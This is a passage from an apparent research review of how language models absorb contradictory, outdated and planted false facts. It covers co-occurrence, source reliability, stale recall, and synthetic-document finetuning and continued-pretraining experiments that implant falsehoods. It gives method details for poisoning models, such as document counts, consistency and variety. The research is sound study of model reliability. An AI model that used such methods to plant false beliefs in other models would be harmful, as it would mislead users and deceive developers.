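Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested four models trained on The Pile, a real pretraining corpus, and counted how many of its documents mention both the subject of a question and a possible answer. The largest model, GPT-J, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, rather than the correct answer, Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. In 38 per cent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right one did. Larger models and fine-tuned models answered more questions correctly, but they still did worse on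 facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

For facts whose answer hardly ever appears with its subject, the figure was 95 per cent rather than 38. This is less striking than it sounds, because almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than the right one does. Kang and Choi do not compare the figure with one for wrong answers chosen at random, which would show how much of it is due to frequency. The documents they counted may also be accurate, since a page can mention Bell Labs and Google without claiming that one owns the other. A model can therefore learn a false answer from accurate text. Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, report a similar weakness in fine-tuning, where models tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

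Among suitable answers, such as cities for a place of birth, the one mentioned most often with the subject is still usually right. Kang and Choi found that always choosing it answered about 60 per cent of questions correctly, and that GPT-J did no better.

When contradictory claims appear equally often in the training data, writing style can affect which one a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each. They put one set into five texts in the style of a newspaper and the other into five in the style of a novel, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all ten. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9 per cent of the time. It favoured correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones 59.5 per cent of the time, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.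 The preference for newspapers over novels was strong for dates of birth (80 per cent) and slight for employers (55 per cent). It persisted when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the question.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal writing because it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama on biographies attributed to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, most of the other texts agreed with the first group. The model then also favoured the first group's version when neither version of a person's biography had majority support. Giving both styles equal support removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, and a nine-to-one majority for the novels reversed it. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can produce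 such a preference in fine-tuning. They ran no pretraining experiment, so we don't know whether the same thing happened in Llama's pretraining.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b on statements that a nonsense word such as "xyz" stood for a famous person. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which acted as the name of its source, so only a source's record could make it look reliable. The training data also included questions about "xyz", with answers that always agreed with the first source's statements and always contradicted the second's. If the first source stated that "xyz" was Cleopatra, for instance, the answers described a queen.

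In a second round of fine-tuning, the data contained statements from both sources about new nonsense words, but no questions that could confirm or refute them. The model still answered later questions more in line with the first source's statements. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable at a billion parameters. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of it.

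The researchers also made the sources less consistent, so that the first was right 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. The model accepted the first source's false statements more readily than the second source's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data favoured the true ones. If pretraining has the same effect, the occasional error in a generally accurate publication could do more harm than the same error on a disreputable site.

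Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot fully explain their results. When they asked directly which name a nonsense word stood for, the model did better with statements from a source it had not seen before than with those from the reliable one. The effect also weakened as they increased the batch size, the number of examples processed in each training step, and nearly disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. The model learned less overall with larger batches, so it is unclear why the effect weakened. But developers use very large batches in pretraining, so the effect may be weaker there.

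### When popularity and reliability point different ways

Style and past reliability may be two forms of the same cue. Both experiments suggest that a model learns which features tend to appear in documents that are consistent with others, then gives more weight to new text with those features. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues is similar, but it mainly concerns how a prompt's wording selects an answer. In the tests by Li and by Krasheninnikov, the questions did not name a source or imitate the favoured style, so the feature must have affected what the model learned from each document. Both effects could occur in the same model.

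The nonsense-word experiment shows that a source's record can outweigh contrary evidence, which conflicts with a simple frequency account, in which a model adopts the claim that most documents support, whoever makes it. Li and colleagues partly reconcile the two, because in their experiment frequency still mattered, but indirectly. The majority determined which sources the model favoured, and the model then followed those sources on questions that had no majority answer.

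This is consistent with the finding that training does not penalize coherent errors. In Krestnikov's corpora, half of the text agreed with the true system and half with the false one, and nothing marked which source a solution came from, so the models had no cue for favoring either system. He did find one cue that the earlier studies had not isolated, the unpredictability of random errors, but it shifted the balance by only about nine points.

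The kind of evidence also differs between cues. Kang and Choi studied ordinary pretraining data but could report only correlations. The other researchers ran controlled experiments, either on small models and artificial text or by fine-tuning existing models. None of these experiments puts frequency in conflict with style or reliability during the pretraining of a large model on ordinary text, which would be needed to tell which cue is strongest.

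False text can have all of these cues. State-controlled newspapers are numerous, formally written and in agreement with one another, so frequency, style and consistency would give a model little basis for discounting them. It is unclear how much a source's appearance matters, though, because apparent credibility has only a weak effect in experiments that teach a model false facts through synthetic documents.

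### Where in the network the answers compete

A model trained on two contradictory documents might store only one of the claims, or store both and choose between them when it answers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where this choice occurs. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed in only one fact, either the person's university or employer, and the other half had one biography. The researchers continued pretraining four open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all of the biographies. They also trained a matched control for each model without the second biographies.

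When asked about the disputed fact, the models gave the second biography's version for about half of the people, as expected when one document supports each version. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the network's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both the conflicted model and its control grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the control continued to grow more certain, while the conflicted model became less certain as a second answer gained probability. The other three models also became uncertain only near their final layers.

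To check that the late layers affect the answer, Pham and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in the conflicted model with that of the same layer in the control. Attention layers carry information from earlier words to the current position, and each contains a few dozen components called heads. In a separate test, they took the 30 heads that most supported the first biography's answer and multiplied their output by five. They counted how often each change switched the model's answer from the second biography's to the first's.

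They repeated both tests on facts about real subjects from DYNAMICQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched, using the most effective layer for each model.

| Model | One layer replaced, invented people | One layer replaced, real subjects | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 21 | 14 | 96 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 43 | 92 | 57 |
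| OPT 2.7B | 67 | 30 | 99 | 68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 59 | 27 | 84 | 48 |

The most effective layer was always among the last few. Amplifying selected heads worked much better than replacing a whole layer. But the method is not a practical remedy for misinformation, because the researchers chose the heads separately for each question, according to which answer they wanted. Anyone using it to correct a model would already have to know the right answer.

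Both methods worked less well for real subjects. Many of these subjects had already appeared in the models' original pretraining data, where the competing answers occur in many contexts. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers, which makes it harder to strengthen one answer without the other. Even these conflicts were partly artificial, because the researchers created them by replacing the answer in an existing text.

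Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that handle contradictions in general. They selected the heads that ranked among the most important for at least half of the invented people and replaced the output of those heads with the control's. This switched 5 to 52 per cent of answers for invented people, depending on the model, and 3 to 29 per cent for real subjects. They think it more likely that separate parts of the network retrieve the two answers and the stronger signal determines which one the model gives. Their search was fairly crude, and they did not examine the other main type of layer, which earlier studies have linked to recalling facts.

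On this account, the model still stores the answer it doesn't give. This fits the arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues, in which both the true and the false result were present just before the output. It may also explain why a small change in wording can bring back a false answer that a model had seemed to reject. When the signals for the two answers are nearly equal, the prompt may only need to strengthen one slightly.

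## Outdated pages that outnumber their updates

When someone new takes over a post, people rarely correct the older pages that name the previous holder. Crawlers keep collecting those pages for as long as they stay online, so a model can be trained on contradictory statements that were each correct when written. Liu and Roth give the example of a model that names Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, a post that Matt Garman took up in June 2024.

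*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, in which a model names someone who held a post during training but no longer does, from confabulation, in which it names someone who never held the post. Removing falsehoods from a corpus does not reduce stale recall, because the pages that cause it were true when they were written.

### Nine thousand pages against one thousand

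Suppose 9,000 pages in a corpus name the former holder of an office and 1,000 name the present one. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the present holder a probability of 0.1. It outputs the former holder's name every time with greedy decoding and nine times in ten with sampling.

Such a ratio can arise in the ordinary course of things. If authors publish 1,000 pages a year naming whoever is in office, and the former holder served for nine years and the successor for one, the corpus will contain exactly these numbers. After T years of the predecessor and t years of the successor, the model's probability for the successor is

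P(present holder) = t / (T + t)

The share of pages that name the successor reaches one half only when the successor has served as long as the predecessor did, even if the corpus was collected up to yesterday.

Repeated crawling can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a developer combines five yearly crawls, each collecting every page then online. The first four collect 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 pages that name the former holder. The fifth collects 9,000 such pages and the 1,000 that name the successor. Unless the developer removes the duplicates, the corpus has 39,000 pages for the former holder, and the successor's probability falls to 2.5 per cent.

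A date in the prompt can reverse the result. Suppose "2026" appears in 400 of the 1,000 newer pages and in 100 of the 9,000 older ones, perhaps because some websites update the year in their footers automatically. If the question mentions 2026, the present holder's probability based on these frequencies is 400/500, or 0.8. The date is 36 times as common in the newer pages, so it moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:1. The word "current" would help much less, because the older pages also described the former holder as current.

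### Which version of Wikipedia a model predicts best

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. *Dated Data* (2024) compares this with what it calls the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model fits most closely. Cheng, Marone and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme 5 per cent. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method needs no access to the training data.

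For models trained on The Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. For the RedPajama model, it was mid-2019, even though its training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the measurement on newer models and found even larger gaps. They also devised a test based on verb tense. Given the words "In 2015 there", a model should continue with "was" if 2015 is in the past and with "is" or "will" if it is not. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones.

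| Model | End of training data | Best-predicted version of Wikipedia | Current year implied by verb tense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
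| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, the Wikipedia method misestimated the end of the training data by an average of 2.7 years, and the tense method by 0.85 years. The difference probably arises because the tense method compares only sentences about one particular year, so the large amount of older text about other years does not affect it. Versions of a Wikipedia article, however, compete with one another, as do the names of successive office holders.

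Cheng and colleagues searched open training corpora for copies of Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. One of the two causes they give is that new crawls contain old pages. A 2023 web crawl still picks up article texts from as far back as 2016, many of them on sites that copied Wikipedia. The developers of Falcon-RW, an open model trained only on filtered web pages, excluded everything from wikipedia.org, but copies on other sites remained in the training data.

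The other cause is imperfect removal of duplicates. Programs that look for repeated text missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and some exact copies also remained in RedPajama. Two versions of an article from different years differ by more than that, so both normally stay in the data.

But removing duplicates can make a model more out of date. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies, and found that the effective cutoff was earlier and less sharp. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the balance between versions of a page sets the effective cutoff, since the models differed mainly in how their developers had processed the same corpus.

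This measurement is limited because perplexity depends on all the wording at the start of an article, most of which has nothing to do with facts that changed. A model that best predicts the 2019 text of an article might still answer questions with facts from 2022. Heavily edited articles are also not typical of the web.

### Answers several years behind the data

Language models often give outdated answers to questions whose answers change over time. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the base versions of OLMo 2 about 18 recurring events and positions, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics, each in three wordings. Only 4 per cent of the answers were current as of 2023, when the training data ends. Another 81 per cent had been correct earlier, and 15 per cent had never been correct. The instruction-tuned versions declined to answer more than half of the questions, and more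 of their answers were current.

*Set the Clock*, by Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), is a larger study, though on older models. They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored each model's answers against the facts of each year separately, by word overlap (F1). Llama 2, whose pretraining data ends in September 2022, scored highest against the facts of 2019.

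The 70-billion-parameter version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 against the answer from whichever year matched best. The second score is inflated because the test questions had 17 different answers on average, which gave a guess many chances to match. Still, the gap suggests that many of the model's wrong answers for 2022 were outdated.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning a date. Its score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9 on questions from other Wikipedia pages. They had chosen questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, so the training mainly taught it which of its existing answers to give. Training on answers from random years did not have this effect, so the model probably had not just learned the format. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question,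 along with five examples, worked almost as well, with a score of 27.4.

Even after fine-tuning, the model was still far from its best-year score, and the researchers still had the most success moving it to 2019. They suspect that the most recent facts appear too rarely in the corpus. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 with ordinary instruction tuning, scored 16.2, no better than the base model. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions and answers, its answers shifted towards 2017. They guess that this reflects the age of the dataset, in which case post-training can also make a model's answers older.

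### Naming the year in the question

A model that gives an outdated answer may never have learned the newer fact, or it may have learned both and prefer the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 8,746 instances between 2010 and 2024 in which a post changed hands, including those of heads of state, chief executives and football coaches. They compared the probabilities that four open base models assigned to the old and new names.

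When asked a plain question with no date, each model preferred the older name in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. The researchers then excluded cases where the model gave the newer name a low probability (on average below about 5 per cent per token) even when the question included a date. In 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of the remaining cases, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it had one. For these cases, adding a short prefix with the year made the model prefer the newer name 61 to 81 per cent of the time. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked only 15 to 42 per cent of the time, as one would expect if the word "current" also appears on old pages to describe the office holders of that time.

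The date prefix succeeded in 61 to 81 per cent of cases, but Hossain and colleagues had selected those cases because one dated wording already produced the newer name. The rate therefore measures how well a second dated wording works where the first one did. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, but only 596 of them met the selection criteria. In the others, either the newer name was hard to recover or the date did not reverse the preference. The researchers also warn that their rates do not estimate how often users receive outdated answers.

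In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which fits the page-counting argument. Successors in much earlier changes had had years to accumulate pages, while those in the latest changes may barely have appeared in the training data.

Many chatbots receive today's date in a hidden instruction before the conversation starts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the effect of this instruction by changing the year in it. A version of OLMo 2 they had trained with such instructions repeated the given year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model, repeated the year every time and adjusted its tenses for 53 per cent of the years tested. A model can therefore give the right year and still write as if it were an earlier year. The format of a test also matters. *ViAdminShift*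 (2026), a test built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites a finding that models often pick the current answer from a list but give an outdated one in their own words.

### Retracted papers and superseded advice

A scientific paper can also go out of date when its journal retracts it. The journal adds a notice, but copies of the abstract and older articles that cite the paper usually stay unchanged. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Their answers wrongly described the article as not retracted in 82 per cent of cases for GPT OSS 120B, 84 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 88 per cent for DeepSeek R1 72B. Answers that correctly identified a retraction often gave the wrong reasons for it.

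The models flagged 12 to 18 per cent of the retracted articles as retracted, but at most 55 of the 34,070 valid articles in a comparison set (well under 1 per cent), so they had probably learned about some of the retractions. The low number of false claims would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that always answered "not retracted" would make none. The test does not measure whether the models would repeat a withdrawn finding when asked about its subject. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one example of OLMo 3 7B Instruct confidently doing so.

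Medical advice often changes without any retraction. A new guideline replaces an old one, but leaflets and health pages based on the old one stay online. *LLMLagBench* (2025) raises the possibility of models relying on recently outdated medical knowledge when making health recommendations. This is plausible given the results for office holders, but there seem to be no good measurements of how often it happens. A count like that of Jia and colleagues could be adapted to compare how many documents support the old advice and how many support the new.

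### Why a truth filter expires

If a developer had deleted every false page from a corpus in 2020, the pages naming Boris Johnson as prime minister would have stayed. A model trained on that corpus and still in use in 2023 would name the wrong prime minister, even though the pages it learned this from were correct when checked. If each office of a given kind changes hands at random, once every five years on average, the share of names still correct t years after the check is e^(−t/5), or 82 per cent after one year and 55 per cent after three.

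Applying an old filter to new pages is worse. In the worked example, a filter whose reference facts predate the change of office would keep the 9,000 outdated pages and delete the 1,000 correct ones as false. The model would then have no pages from which to learn the present holder's name, so including a date in the prompt could not elicit it. The knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used to check medical answers has the same weakness.

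An up-to-date filter could delete the 9,000 older pages instead. This would correct today's answer, but the model would lose the evidence of who held the office before, along with everything else those pages contain. After the next change of officeholder, the developer would have to filter the corpus and train the model again.

Developers can instead keep both sets of pages and tell the model when each was written. Liu and Roth list models that use timestamps among the proposed remedies. Developers can also repeat newer text, as The Pile's developers repeated Wikipedia. In the example, each of the 1,000 newer pages would have to appear nine times to make the odds even. Both approaches require knowing when a page was written, but a crawl records only when it collected the page.

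## False facts taught through synthetic documents

A date in the question was sometimes enough to replace an outdated answer with a current one. Slocum and colleagues tested whether training can make a false claim harder to dislodge. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains an existing model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They taught 24 false facts this way, one at a time, mostly to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open, post-trained model from Meta. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

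### Forty thousand documents for each fact

The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per fact, at a cost of about $80.

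The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4. Without these two measures, the models tended to bring up the false fact when answering loosely related questions. The training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's own.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less compute. For the first, Claude, a model from Anthropic, wrote 20 persuasive instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used whichever worked best. For the second, they used AlphaEdit, a program that changes associations directly in a model's weights, much as Han and colleagues did with medical facts.

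### Testing a belief about cakes

The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how far a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They measured how the model used the claim in related tasks, how firmly it kept to the claim when challenged, and how it represented the claim internally.

For related tasks, they asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked it about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another version of Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. The researchers left out unclear answers when they calculated their rates.

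To test resistance, they told the model that its latest training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also showed it a passage containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns.

To test how the model represents the planted claim internally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They then applied it to statements about cakes. If the probe labels the planted 450°F as true and the correct 350°F as false, the model represents the planted claim more like a known truth than a known falsehood.

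### Results by plausibility

The researchers sorted the facts into four grades by how strongly the model's earlier training was likely to contradict them. The last column of the table refers to a stricter probe, described below.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example of a false fact | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Frequent, but also in the untrained model | Mostly kept | Missed all |
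| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Frequent | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four | Frequent | Mostly kept | Generally detected |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less frequent | Often dropped | Generally detected |

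Prompting also led models to use the false facts in related tasks, but they often abandoned the facts when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. Only synthetic documents did well on both, and only for facts below the egregious grade.

The results for events after the training data ends are the least informative. The researchers chose surprising real events, and in the false versions these events never happened, which is often what the model would have guessed anyway.

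The Kansas vote is a better test, because Llama's training data included the real result. In August 2022, 59 per cent of voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The trained model said the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, and repeated this after the warning that its training had included something false. The prompted model gave the real result after the same warning. When the researchers asked the trained model to find the error in its earlier answer, it raised a muddled point about a six-week abortion ban, then gave the false result again.

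The debates are weaker evidence of resistance than they look. In the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues print, Claude argues that such a narrow margin could hardly have had immediate legal consequences, but it never mentions that the amendment failed. The trained models were much more likely to abandon the false facts when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. Untrained models were about as easy to sway in the other direction, accepting most kinds of false fact when the search results supported them. The planted facts therefore seem to withstand argument much better than documents in the prompt.

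The researchers also taught six of the false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in text before it answers, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of their methods for lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the false answers, and the model switched between the true and false answers partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, then decided on 450°F.

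### Using the wrong law of gravity and rejecting it

Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's law, and would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. The model trained on the false inverse-cube law applied it to physics problems, and the law also affected the model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was false in it, the model identified the law as the error.

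The most likely explanation is that training raised the probability of the false law without removing the true one. Pham and colleagues found signs of the same effect in models trained on conflicting biographies. Asking the model to find the error makes a correction more likely, and Llama's pretraining text must have contained the correct law many times.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that after training, the odds in favour of the false answer are 9:1 for gravity and 999:1 for the Kansas vote. On ordinary questions the model gives the false answer 90 per cent of the time for gravity and 99.9 per cent for Kansas, so it seems to have learned both. If a request for criticism divides the odds by 30, the rate falls to 23 per cent for gravity but only to 97 per cent for Kansas. Implausible facts could therefore look almost as well established as plausible ones until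 someone challenges them.

The researchers found some evidence that earlier training plays a role. Before teaching the facts, they gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false options. For most tests, this probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well the 24 facts took hold. The model's own ratings of how plausible the facts were, on a scale of 1 to 10, predicted this less well.

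### What the probes detected

The ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true, except the most egregious. It also classified claims that appeared only in the prompt as true, though models often abandoned those claims under pressure. A "true" classification from this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false and 20 true facts to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not taught it. They trained probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Because some of the planted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents. The probes still detected most of the false facts, except for the more plausible events in the table.

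A probe may detect a planted fact even if the model does not represent it as false. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers suspect that the probes relied partly on this. The model could therefore represent planted facts differently from ordinary knowledge because of how Claude writes about unexpected discoveries.

### Consistency, realism and variety

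To find out what made the documents effective, the researchers started with a poor set that made vague claims, contradicted the intended story and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Revising the documents to agree with the story, or to state the false fact more directly, made the training much more effective. Making them look more realistic mattered much less. The original Llama model rated most of the finished documents as highly artificial, yet training on them changed its answers.

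The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also had little effect. The researchers replaced them with famous ones or believable invented ones, or removed them, and the results were about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

This need not contradict the experiments in which models favoured newspaper style or a source with a good record. Those experiments gave the model competing claims, and style or source affected which one it adopted. Here all the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so there was no competing claim for the model to adopt instead.

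To test the effect of document variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as those trained on varied documents, but they used the false fact much less in related tasks.

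Repeating a small set of documents was much less effective than using many different ones for teaching one egregious false claim, that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. The rate of false answers on this subject was 80 per cent with 40,000 different documents and 50 per cent with 2,000 documents repeated many times.

Models with 1 to 72 billion parameters gave false answers to open questions about equally often regardless of size, and the larger models favoured the false facts more on two harder tests. The method worked best on Llama 3.3 70B, but this may be partly because the researchers developed it on that model.

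### Repeating false answers in continued pretraining

Slocum and colleagues embedded each falsehood in a detailed story. Churina and colleagues instead repeated simple wrong answers, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger or that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 facts. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other styles. The training settings imply roughly 900 short texts per fact, with no ordinary web pages mixed in.

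When 10 per cent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the texts were false, and to above 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The paper's abstract reports a rate above 55 per cent whenever at least half the texts were false, but the detailed results for exactly half are only about half that high.

Between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, about 10 per cent were false when a tenth of the texts were false, and a little over 40 per cent when half were. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training texts would give similar results, though the original pretraining may have given the true version some advantage.

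The models moved furthest towards the false answer on common, concrete facts and less on specialised ones. This is unexpected, because well-known facts should have the most support from earlier training and so be the hardest to overwrite. One possible reason is that the false answers were all plausible one-word substitutes. Replacing "puck" with "ball" contradicts much less of a model's other knowledge than changing the law of gravity. The lack of ordinary text in the training may also have left little to reinforce the common facts.

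Churina and colleagues define belief as a preference between two answers, so it is unclear how much this training produced belief in a fuller sense. Early in training, the models could also support their false answers with explanations, for example that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into fragments and repetition. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell sharply. Results from late in training therefore come from damaged models, and may not apply when a developer adds some false pages to a large, varied update.

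The paper's figure of 100,000 tokens for the first visible shift is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 1,000 steps, and the paper's settings allowed up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the total may have been closer to a million.

The two studies also differ on whether a false fact carries over to other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on English documents and got false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. When Churina and colleagues asked their models questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers, but more of the answers that replaced them were unclear rather than repetitions of the planted falsehood. Churina and colleagues used much smaller models, which may explain the difference.

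### Moving a false fact between prompts and models

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag. The training documents covered up to 10,000 false facts, and each document followed a tag that stated its fact. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B with facts it had not seen in training. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

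The original model did this 9 per cent of the time on simple questions, because it usually attributed the fact to the prompt. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after 10,000. Training can therefore teach a model to treat text in a certain position as its own knowledge, even when the claim is new. However, the same program generated both the training and test facts, and the effect was smaller on facts from two public datasets.

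Training a finished assistant on invented documents can also make it treat unrelated fictional people and companies as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* and call it reality drift. After they trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing unusual model behaviours, it gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used roughly halved this kind of error, so the models Slocum and colleagues trained were probably less affected.

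Nutter and colleagues propose a remedy called grafting. They train the adapter on the pretrained model, before any post-training, and then add the resulting change to the finished assistant. If W is the pretrained model's weights, P the change from post-training and D the change from the synthetic documents, then

grafted weights = W + P + D

Here D comes from training that starts from W alone. The usual method starts from W + P, so training on the documents can interfere with what the model learned in post-training.

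Nutter and colleagues tested this with five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Grafting scored 82 out of 100 for installing the facts, compared with 93 for direct training, and avoided 73 per cent of the reality drift on made-up names. So a false fact learned by a pretrained model can reappear in the assistant built from it. But carrying out post-training again, instead of adding P, might weaken the false fact, as instruction tuning weakened the preferences for companies in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

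### From synthetic documents to scattered web pages

The number of synthetic documents behind each fact, 40,000, is close to the 46,000 that Jia and colleagues estimated for the link between vaccines and autism in Dolma. But the synthetic documents made up half of the documents in training and all agreed with one another, while those in Dolma are a tiny part of the corpus and are outnumbered by documents that reject the claim. The synthetic documents also came after all post-training, so no later stage could weaken their effect.

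One difference has the opposite effect. Slocum and colleagues had to overcome what Llama had already learned, but a model in ordinary pretraining sees true and false pages together, before it has learned an answer. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents could therefore be too high or too low for a web corpus.

The role of plausibility seems more likely to carry over, because it depends on how much other text contradicts a claim. Less text contradicts an invented detail about a little-known drug or a local election than contradicts an inverse-cube law of gravity.

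Consistency probably matters in pretraining too, which fits Krestnikov's finding that training gives the truth no advantage over coherent errors. A thousand articles telling the same story about a vaccine would reinforce one another more than a thousand unrelated rumours. If variety also matters, a campaign that repeats one story in recipes, news reports and technical manuals would affect a wider range of a model's outputs than one that republishes a single article. Even poor imitations of human writing would probably still teach a model the story, judging by the documents that Llama itself rated as artificial.

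Scattered falsehoods are much less certain to produce beliefs as resistant to challenge as those in Llama. Testing this would require mixing documents containing such falsehoods into pretraining data at realistic rates, alongside pages that contradict them, then post-training the model and repeating the tests of belief depth. The experiment would also need a matched control.

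## Fiction, satire, quotation and debunking as training text

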